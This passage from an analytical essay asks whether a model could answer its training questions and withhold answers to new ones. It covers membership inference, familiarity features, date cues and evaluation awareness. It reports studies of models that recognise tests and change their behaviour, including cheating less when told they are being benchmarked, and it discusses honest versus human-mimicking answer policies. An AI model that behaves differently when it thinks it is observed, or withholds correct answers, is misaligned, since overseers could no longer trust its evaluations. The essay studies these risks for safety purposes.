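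Yang and colleagues instead subtract the bits that the final model needs for the training answers. Their measure is about 166,000 bits for a network that has fitted 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10. The difference between the two measures is the number of training items times the gap between the loss on new items and the loss on training items. This difference measures what the network has stored about particular answers, and it is nearly the same as what Tan and colleagues measured for additions. So a network can have a low figure by Donoway and colleagues' measure even if it has memorised many answers.

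### Rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Feldman argued that memorising individual items can be necessary for accuracy when many kinds of item are rare, although it has so far looked like a waste of space whenever a rule is available. Suppose half of all exam questions belong to 500,000 rare kinds, each making up one in a million questions. Each kind has its own answer, which no rule can derive from the others. In a training set of a million questions, about 184,000 of these kinds appear exactly once.

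About 18% of new questions belong to one of those 184,000 kinds. A predictor has to guess the answer to such a question unless it has stored the single training example of that kind. The training procedure also can't distinguish unusual examples of a kind that will come up again from mistakes or oddities, so it may have to fit both to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman and Zhang tested this argument on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They scored each training image by how much more often networks classified it correctly when trained on it than when not. Networks trained without the high-scoring images were less accurate on test images. They also found cases where training on one unusual image helped networks classify a similar test image.

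This kind of remembering is almost the opposite of withholding, because it improves accuracy only if the predictor applies what it remembers to new questions. In the exam example, the predictor needs to store an answer for each rare kind of question and a way to recognise that kind. It does not need to store which question of that kind was in the training set.

But some prediction problems require a predictor to store much more. Brown and colleagues' *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) proves that, for these problems, every sufficiently accurate training procedure must retain nearly all the information in many of its training items, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. Morris and colleagues trace the statistical version of their definition to this paper.

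A single example does not show which of its details matter. Suppose each question consists of 1,000 bits, and all questions of one kind have the same values in certain positions, while the other positions are random. One question of a rare kind is not enough to determine which positions are fixed. If the training procedure discards some of that question's bits, it may lose the ones needed to recognise the next question of that kind, so it has to keep nearly all of them.

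For the 184,000 kinds that appear once, this would take up to 184 million bits. It would give the predictor far more bits per question than a membership filter needs. A new question of the same kind would match the stored one in the fixed positions but differ in about half of the others, so the predictor could tell the two apart with a short program that checks for an exact match. The theorem covers only specially constructed problems, but in those, an accurate predictor already stores most of what it would need to withhold answers to new questions of these kinds.

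## Whether language models recognise their training data and act on it

A network that stores details of its training questions can withhold answers to other questions only if it can use those details while it is running. Most research on language models deals with an easier task called membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out which texts a model was trained on. The training texts are called members, and all other texts are non-members.

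### How outsiders look for training texts

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so the attacker labels a text as training data if its loss is below some cut-off. However, a model can predict some texts easily without having seen them. For example, a new weather report made of stock phrases may have a lower loss than a training text full of unusual names.

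An attacker can correct for this with a reference model trained on similar texts but not on the one in question. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the basic version, which subtracts the reference model's loss from the target model's. Suppose the target model's loss is 2.0 bits per token on the weather report and 5.0 on the text with unusual names, while the reference model's losses are 2.0 and 5.6. The difference is zero for the weather report and -0.6 for the text with unusual names, so the text with unusual names is more likely to have been in the target model's training data.

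Stronger attacks use many reference models. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains each of them on a random half of a pool of texts, so any given text is in the training data of about half the models. The attacker then has two sets of losses for the text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that did not, and checks which set the target model's loss fits better.

Researchers usually score an attack by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Because an attack can have a low AUC and still be reliable on a few texts, researchers also report the share of members it catches at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. An attack that recognises a tenth of members with certainty and guesses on every other text has an AUC of only 0.55, but it catches about 11% of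 members at that rate. An attack with the same AUC that relies on weak evidence about every text might catch fewer than 2%.

If a predictor answers all its training questions and withholds answers to a share w of new ones, an attacker who uses only whether a question gets an answer has an AUC of (1 + w)/2. If such a predictor withholds answers to 40% of new questions, the best possible attack therefore has an AUC of at least 0.7. Published attacks may be weaker than the best possible one, so a low AUC suggests a limit on withholding but does not prove it.

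### What the attacks find

Early attempts to detect whether a text was in a language model's training data had poor results. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) compared training texts from the Pile with held-out ones and found that the attacks often did little better than guessing. The study avoided the expense of training reference models, so it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models retained little about individual texts.

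In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on web text. They used 128 reference models for each attack. When a model saw each text once and had about 20 training tokens per parameter, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547, for a model with 489 million parameters, to 0.699, for one with 85 million, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

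Texts from late in training were easier to detect, and the most detectable texts were often long. Training on the same data in a different random order could reverse the result for an individual text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one model, 713 were in its training data, but the model could hardly reproduce any of them. Generating even the easiest one with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. So a text can be detectable as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

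Training texts are easier to detect when a model sees them repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters once on a full dataset and got a detection AUC of 0.620. Two passes through half the dataset, which took the same amount of training, gave 0.744. With a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

The success of a loss attack also depends on the size of the training set. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this success from a model's capacity divided by the number of training passages, then tested it on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured success by F1 score, which combines the share of training passages an attack identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct, and they treat 0.5 as guessing. The first column below uses their estimate of about 3.6 bits of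 capacity per parameter.

| Capacity per 64-token passage | Predicted score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 74 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

(The constants printed with the formula would make detection easier as the training set grows, which contradicts these results, so the measured scores are the safer guide.)

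A membership filter with 33 bits per passage would wrongly accept only about one new passage in ten billion. In models with the same capacity per passage, the loss attack barely beats guessing. These models had more than enough capacity to record their training passages, but their losses show little sign that they did.

Morris and colleagues note that contemporary language models have at least 100 training tokens per parameter. That leaves about 2.3 bits of capacity for each 64-token passage, and their formula predicts that a loss attack on an average passage will fail.

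Fine-tuning data is much easier to detect than pretraining data. An adapter that can hold 80 million bits has 8,000 bits for each of 10,000 questions. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, and engineers often run through the set several times. If they have published the model from before fine-tuning, an attacker can use it as a reference model. Signals from pretraining data are weak because the model sees each text only a few times within a huge corpus, according to *Gap-K%* (2026).

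### Training questions that are easy to detect

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, since other differences can distort the scores. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest, only compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression.

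This average combines very different results for different kinds of text. For the more effective attacks, the AUC averaged 0.57 on mathematical web pages but 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. On GSM8K, the five best attacks averaged 0.97 for the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, and 0.99 for an OLMo 3 model of the same size.

Problems written for a maths dataset were far easier to detect than mathematical text from the web, and repetition doesn't explain the difference. A set of GSM8K problems with step-by-step solutions appeared 1.25 times on average in the training data and had an AUC of 0.90, while one set of web texts appeared nine times and had an AUC of 0.62. Shi and colleagues attribute the high scores to the type of data.

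Exam questions resemble GSM8K more than they resemble web pages, so the average AUC of 0.68 probably understates how well an outsider could recognise training questions. An AUC near 1 allows almost any amount of withholding, but it isn't evidence that the model withholds answers, because a slightly lower loss on familiar wording can produce that AUC even if the model solves every new problem.

The best attack trained on labelled examples of members and non-members had an AUC of 0.68 when the examples came from the test domain, and 0.61 when they came from the other eight domains. Transfer across domains matters for withholding because a program that acts on a trace can be very short if one test works for every kind of question. If the models' predictions contain a general mark of familiarity, these attacks did not learn to use it well.

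### Near-copies

The line between members and non-members of a training set is not always clear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because a text outside the training set may share much of its wording with texts inside it, and a lightly edited member no longer matches the original. Shi and colleagues accepted a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. They had to leave out arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, because no candidate non-members from these sources passed the test.

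Suppose a training question asks how fast a train is going if it covers 60 miles in two hours, and a new question asks the same about a bus. A filter that stores fingerprints of the training questions will treat the bus question as new, because any change in wording changes the fingerprint. A neural network is likely to process the two questions in almost the same way, which helps it answer both but makes it harder to answer the training question and withhold an answer to the new one.

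### How useful the signal would be to the model

These attacks use information that the model doesn't have when it answers or withholds an answer. LiRA compares the model with 128 others, and any loss attack can use the solution as well as the question.

Suppose a model could nevertheless compute a score as informative as the best one Hayes and colleagues obtained for models that saw each text once. If the scores of training questions and new questions follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that lets through 99% of training questions will exclude only about 6% of new ones. The file-compression attack had an AUC of 0.99 on GSM8K for the largest OLMo 2 model. Under the same assumption, a score that good would let the model answer 99% of its training questions and withhold answers to about 83% of new ones.

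For typical pretraining text, the known signals of whether a model was trained on it are too weak to support much withholding. They would be strong enough for some sets of exam-like questions, if the model could compute them from the question alone. Membership inference attacks cannot show whether it does so, because they use only the model's outputs.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

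Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For instance, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers of the network. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features less active.

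Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to see whether the model used them. They asked the two-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused to answer some of them even without any changes. When they increased the unknown-name feature, it refused almost all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter model.

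Increasing the unknown-name feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to the place where it occurs. Strengthening the feature reduced this attention, even for known names. So in this model a single internal signal can stop the retrieval of facts stored in the weights, much as the membership test does in a withholding predictor.

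But "known" in this study means that the model can recall facts about a name, not that the name appeared in the training data. If the training data mention a player only once, the model may recall nothing about him and treat his name as unknown. A question about Michael Jordan contains a known name even if nobody has asked that question before. The features seem to track how well the training data covered a subject. They have not been shown to distinguish a training question from a new one on the same subject.

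### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how familiarity affects refusals in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining for lack of information are active by default. When a question mentions something familiar to the model, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

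The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the features. When they activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he played chess. Other interventions worked less well. For example, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

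The model declines by default and answers only on recognition, as a withholding predictor could. But when the researchers suppressed its refusal to answer about Batkin, it made up a sport. It had no answer to withhold, so in this respect it resembled a lookup table that refuses unlisted questions rather than a multiplication program that blocks its own correct answers.

The known-entity features may also suppress the default refusal when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. For example, the model once credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper that he did not write. Guo and Li's account of confident errors suggests that some mistakes of this general kind are unavoidable when memory is limited.

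Recognising well-covered subjects takes few extra bits, because the model has to store facts about those subjects anyway. A list of individual training questions would take additional bits. This mechanism would withhold answers to new questions if it used a training-question signal in place of the known-entity signal, but nothing in Anthropic's experiments indicates that the model has such a signal.

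### Teaching models to decline

In refusal tuning, engineers fine-tune a model to decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly and to keep answering those it gets right. They sort the questions by whether it can answer them, so the method does not directly train the model to distinguish training questions from new ones.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines how well this training carries over to other questions. It distinguishes errors that the model makes without drawing on knowledge of the subject from errors that draw on it. Naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace would be an error of the second type, since he lived there but was born in Honolulu. When the refusal examples came from the first type, the model learned to decline other questions of that type, but it declined only 28% of questions that led to the second. When it was trained on 1,000 examples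 of the second type, it still declined only 33% of new examples.

The study explains this by the model's internal states. Errors made without knowledge of the subject involve similar states, so the model can learn a general rule for declining. Errors made despite knowledge of the subject involve states that vary with the subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn. To decline all new questions, a model would need a pattern that appears in all of them but not in its training questions, even when both concern the same well-known subjects.

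Engineers who tried to train a model directly to decline new questions would also face the problem that a question is no longer new once they use it as a training example. The model could learn to decline those examples without learning to decline questions it has never seen. Guo and Li could avoid this by generating fresh random strings, but engineers working with exam questions would need a constant supply of new ones.

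### Old questions and fresh ones

When researchers suspect that the questions in a published benchmark have leaked into training data, they can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. A model that fails on the new questions may simply be unable to answer them.

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 old questions right and 80% of 1,000 fresh ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. The fresh questions may be harder, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people, or to models trained before the old questions appeared.

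If the two sets are equally hard, the most likely explanation is that the model has memorised some of the answers. It may be able to solve 80% of questions of this kind and have memorised the answers to half of the remaining training questions, while doing its best on every fresh one. But it would get the same scores, 90% on the training questions and 80% on the fresh ones, if it could solve 90% of both sets and withheld answers to a ninth of the fresh questions it could solve.

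The model answers 80% of the fresh questions correctly, so it can be withholding correct answers to at most 20% of them. But the ten-point drop does not establish that it is withholding any.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative. If the model lacks ability, its mistakes should be concentrated among the hardest questions. A membership test with no regard for difficulty would reject easy fresh questions as often as hard ones. A model that solves nearly every two-step problem and fails on many eight-step problems is therefore probably not using such a test. (A program could limit its withholding to hard questions, in which case researchers would have to look at how it works inside.)

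Ordinary training also favours the explanation that involves stored answers, because storing them reduces the training loss and withholding does not.

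## When new questions can be recognised without remembering the old ones

Suppose engineers train a predictor on a million exam questions written before 2027, and people then ask it about events in 2027. A membership filter that rejects 99% of the new questions takes 6.6 million bits. The rule "refuse if the question mentions anything after 2026" might take a hundred bits, and it rejects all the new questions.

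### What a cue costs

Let C be the code length of a program that answers every question correctly, and k the number of extra bits for the date rule. Part of k specifies the date, which takes about 15 bits for one day out of a century. The rest encodes how to find dates in a question and refuse to answer. If the program already works out dates to answer history questions, this second part can be short.

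The number of training questions doesn't affect k. The filter takes 6,600 bits for a thousand questions and 6.6 billion for a billion, while the date rule takes 100 bits for either. The Occam bound doesn't exclude the rule either, because questions about 2027 have zero probability under the distribution that produced the training questions.

A code gives each program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). The plain rule is k bits shorter than the same rule with the date test, so it starts with 2^k times the weight. Each training question eliminates the programs that get it wrong, but these two get every training question right, so the ratio is still 2^k after ten billion questions. By contrast, a program that refuses a random half of all questions has a one in two chance of surviving each new training question.

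Under MDL, the plain rule always scores k bits better. But the factor of 2^k compares it with a single cue rule. A language may allow nearly 2^k different k-bit cues, so the combined weight of the cue rules could approach that of the plain rule. Most of these rules would test for properties that no question has. The training data can eliminate only the rules whose cues occur in it.

Suppose the engineers add 1,000 random questions about 2027, with answers. The date rule refuses all of them, so it no longer fits the training set. A program that answers these thousand but still refuses other questions about 2027 has to recognise the thousand, and the earlier argument applies to them. If the engineers chose the answering routine beforehand and the program adds at most 100 bits to it, the chance that it refuses more than 8% of new questions about 2027 is at most one in a million. However, the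 rule "refuse if the question mentions anything after 2027" fits the larger training set and is at least as short as the old rule.

A cue can also replace part of the answering routine, which makes the program shorter. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tested this with small transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions step by step. During training, a planted signal, such as an earlier number in the working, always agreed with the answer. In all six versions of the experiment, the networks answered at least 99.7% of new questions correctly when the signal still agreed with the answer. When it no longer did, they answered at most 15% correctly, and between 70% and 99% of their answers followed the signal.

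These networks had learned to read the signal instead of doing the calculation, so they were probably not withholding anything. The experiment is good evidence that training finds cues that simplify the task. Adding a date test to a working rule doesn't simplify the task, so we can infer little from the result about whether training would produce such a test.

### Properties too rare to appear in training

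Some cues occur in the training distribution, but so rarely that the training set may contain none. If a share p of questions contains a cue, the chance that none of n independent draws contains it is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). For a million draws, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. So if none of a million training questions mentions a certain village, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million questions in the distribution do.

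A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still receive up to 300 a day about the village. To reduce this limit to one a day, the engineers would have to find no mention of the village in 300 million training questions.

The calculation also assumes that they chose the property beforehand, but a program could use any property that happened to be missing from the training questions. Allowing for every property that takes at most 100 bits to describe raises the limit to (100 × ln 2 + ln 20)/1,000,000, or 72 in a million. This is the common form of the Occam bound, counting only the bits added to a fixed answering routine. The service could then receive up to 7,200 such questions a day.

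Researchers who look for rare misbehaviour face the same problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined about 700,000 samples of real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten kinds. With 95% confidence, the audit would find every kind with a frequency above 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases in the sample. At 100 million conversations a day, a kind just below this threshold would occur nearly 2,900 times daily.

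Williams and colleagues also warn that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance is about 10%.) They suggest sampling more heavily from situations where failures are likely and correcting the estimates afterwards. This helps only if researchers can guess which situations those are.

### Telling old texts from new without consulting the model

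Cues that distinguish new texts from old ones have caused problems in research on membership inference. When developers keep a model's training data secret, researchers have to guess which texts were in it and find similar texts that were not, often by choosing ones published later. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such datasets. They wrote simple programs that tried to identify the training texts without querying any model, and compared these programs with the best published attacks.

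| Dataset | Measure | Best attack on a model | Program without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | Caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
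| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On the other two datasets, the programs were ahead by less than one percentage point.

WikiMIA's training texts are pages about events before 2017, and its other texts are about events after 2022. One program classified a page as training text if the latest date in it was before 2023. This rule alone caught 52.3% of the training texts, more than the best attack did. The 94.7% figure came from a classifier that used only the words on each page and was trained on 80% of the pages and tested on the rest.

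The differences were sometimes hard to foresee. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset contained only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the website later, after it had changed the format of its prefaces. Some links ended in ".htm" in one group and ".html" in the other. In LAION-MI, the captions from outside the training set were machine translations, which lacked certain characters found in the originals.

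Das and colleagues conclude that these datasets provide no evidence about whether the attacks extract anything from a model. But a withholding predictor could use the same differences. With the WikiMIA classifier, it could answer questions about 95% of its training pages, without storing a list of them, and refuse questions about 95% of other pages.

Not all of these programs would work for withholding. The one for earlier arXiv papers classifies a paper as training text if it cites nothing from 2022 or later. It never classified a new paper as training text, but it missed nine-tenths of the training papers, so a predictor that relied on it would withhold answers about those too. A withholding predictor needs a property that new items have and its training items lack. For example, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name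 of a model released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline. But most new papers contain neither term, so a predictor using a rule based on them would still answer questions about most new papers.

Later benchmarks differ in how well they deal with the problem. WikiMIA-24 only moves the dates, so it probably has the same flaw, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger pool. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses a cleaned random split of the Pile, and three kinds of classifier given only the text could not distinguish the two halves. On this split, none of the published attacks it tested did significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

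*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) goes further by comparing two training runs of OLMo 2 at the same stage, so one model can serve as a reference for the other. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the true signal is small when the examples a model trained on resemble those it didn't. Stronger attacks by Hayes and colleagues showed that the signal is not always zero.

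### Past and future

A language model's own predictions also start to get worse around the date its training data ends. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predicted newspaper articles from each month. For models trained on the Pile, predictions began to get worse in early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in that collection. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained only on historical texts on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Each model's predictions started to get worse around the date its training data ended.

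*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred each model's "current year" from verb tense, which shows whether the model treats a given year as past or future. Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average.

So models contain information about where their training data ends, but these averages don't show how reliably a model could tell whether a single question falls before or after that point. An obscure event from 1950 may be as unfamiliar to it as a famous one from 2027. For instance, the unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues studied responded to misspelled names as well as to new songs. The task is much easier when the question states its date.

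A drop in performance after the cutoff is weak evidence that a model acts on the date. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models from the GPT-3 period on 17 tasks. The models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer on datasets released before their training data was collected. On later datasets they rarely beat it by a significant margin. A date rule would produce this pattern, but Li and Flanigan attribute it to examples of the older tasks in the training data. They checked that the newer datasets were not harder for models trained specifically on them. If they are right, the models could not do the newer tasks and were not withholding answers.

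### Tests and real use

Another possible cue is whether a conversation is part of a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise this "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit the first systematic measurement to Needham and colleagues (2025), who tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out tasks.

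Li and colleagues used 12 models and 746 transcripts, many from newer tests. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.89 could answer 99% of test questions and withhold answers to about 28% of those from real use.

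Some of the differences had nothing to do with testing. In a separate comparison of real-use transcripts, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as least like tests. Differences in which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. The two groups can differ in ways the researchers did not intend, as in the datasets that Das and colleagues examined.

Williams and colleagues found a much larger difference with GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". If a predictor could make the same judgement before answering, it could withhold answers in about 95% of real conversations and still pass nearly every test. But GPT-5.2 read complete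 transcripts and was asked directly whether they were tests, whereas a model in use sees only the conversation so far and isn't asked.

A model's internal activity can also contain this information when nobody asks the model for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

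### Acting on the difference

None of these measurements shows that a model changes its answers when it recognises a test. But a model can learn to do so, at least when its training rewards the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. The model treated any contact with a fictional testing company as a test. When the researchers shifted its internal activity towards the real-use state, it added fewer type hints.

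Some evidence also comes from models without this special training. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Because only that line changed, this is more direct evidence of acting on a cue than any detection score. However, peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

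Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which six models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a test than in similar real use. In the test, models that correctly guessed its purpose succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions. A model's belief about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test, although the researchers caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched.

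Researchers sometimes detect an influence without measuring its effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema criticises the report for giving little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour.

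These results make it unsafe to assume that a model ignores the difference between tests and real use. However, they concern cheating and warnings, and are not examples of a model that gives correct answers in tests and withholds them in real use.

### Which cues engineers can remove

Random splitting removes every systematic difference between two halves of the same pool, so it is the right method for measuring what a model remembers about individual items. But it cannot show how a program responds to something absent from the pool. If the whole pool dates from before 2027, for example, a program that refuses questions about 2027 will pass on both halves.

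Collecting newer data can eliminate a particular date rule, but a rule that takes effect later could remain, because every training set ends before people start using the finished predictor. Engineers can test the predictor on each new year's questions as they arrive. Training on invented questions with future dates would eliminate a rule that reads only the date, but perhaps not one that recognises real events.

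If a cue lies outside the question, engineers may be able to hide it. In the arithmetic experiments, a second group of networks was given only the current step of each calculation, without the text that contained the planted signal. These networks answered between 86% and 99.7% of questions correctly after the signal became unreliable. Engineers could likewise delete a date stamp from an exam question, but they would have to keep the event it asks about.

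Engineers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and all three of their measures differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between the two. Engineers could also train on a random sample of real conversations, so that the training data and real use no longer differ in setting.

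Tools make this harder. A model that edits files or sends messages needs to receive realistic results, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the results. At first, a model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the program files, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Simulations may have to keep improving, since Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that newer models detect inconsistencies that earlier ones missed.

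The task itself can also be a cue. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between features of the environment and features of the task that suggest a test. Some of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect that such a task was a test, even in a perfect copy of a real working environment.

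## What the argument implies for honest and deceptive models

People can check only some of the answers they want from an AI system. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system that learns to make money and also to answer questions about the world. Its engineers train it on questions that people can reliably answer, and hope it will answer all other questions honestly too. For example, if the system buys shares because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks about the company.

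The extra length that a membership test adds to a program gives some reason to hope that training will produce honest models. A program that answers checked questions honestly and gives false answers to the rest seems to need such a test to tell the two kinds apart, and an honest program does not need one. Training should therefore produce an honest system if honest answering is the shortest rule that fits the checked answers, any departure from it on unchecked questions takes an extra test, and training favours short programs. Christiano has the impression that many of the researchers who are optimistic about AI expect some training strategy to make capable models generalise honestly.

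The Occam bound supports this conclusion for new questions that people could check, without any assumption about what training favours. But the bound doesn't apply to questions that nobody can check, because the training set can't include them, so for those the argument depends on all three premises.

### Saying what a person would say

Christiano replies that another rule, giving the answer a person would give, fits the checked answers equally well. Suppose the question is whether an invoice is genuine. On ordinary invoices, the honest answer and an auditor's answer agree. If a forgery is good enough to fool every auditor, the system may have detected it, but a program that predicts the auditor's answer returns "genuine".

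This program withholds a correct answer without storing a list of training questions or testing whether anyone can check the answer. It applies one rule to every question, so it needs neither the millions of bits for a membership filter nor the hundred or so for a cue. The premise that any departure from honesty requires an extra test is therefore false.

Christiano calls this kind of behaviour the instrumental policy, and defines it more broadly as giving whatever answer scores best in training. Therefore, if people can't tell good answers from bad ones, replacing human answers with another scoring method doesn't remove the problem.

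He gives two reasons why training might produce such a program. One is that a system that already has to predict people can reuse its machinery for doing so, whereas honest answering may need new machinery to put the system's internal representations into words. Suppose the honest translation routine takes 50,000 bits, and a routine that looks up the predicted human answer takes 2,000. If each program has a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, the imitating program starts with 2^48,000 times the weight of the honest one. Checked questions don't reduce this ratio, because both programs answer all of them correctly.

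If the system had no other use for a model of people, the imitating program would have to include one, and the honest program could easily be shorter. (A preference for fast programs might also favour honesty, since an imitating program may have to work out what is true and then what a person would make of it.)

The other reason is mistakes in the training answers. Suppose auditors got 1% of a million answers wrong, in ways that a good model of auditors would predict. By the binary entropy formula, the honest program would need about 81,000 bits of corrections to reproduce those answers, while the imitating program would need none. Even if the honest program were 50,000 bits shorter to begin with, its total description would be longer.

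With ten million answers, the corrections would take about 810,000 bits, so collecting more data of the same quality makes the problem worse. Checking the answers more carefully helps a lot. With one mistake per 10,000 answers, a million answers need only about 1,500 bits of corrections. Random slips don't affect the comparison because neither program can predict them.

### Whether simplicity favours the honest program

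Evan Hubinger, who worked on this problem with Christiano, compares the two programs in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Both build a model of the world from their input and deduce statements from that model. They differ only in the last step. The honest program translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back. The mimicking program treats the question as a string of characters and searches its deductions for what a person would say in response, without having to interpret the question itself.

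On its own, the honest step takes far more bits, because it has to specify how the internal language corresponds to English. But a world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about English, which the honest step might reuse. Hubinger thinks this could very plausibly remove the mimicking program's advantage. The two programs would then be about equally long, and engineers would still need another way to favour the honest one.

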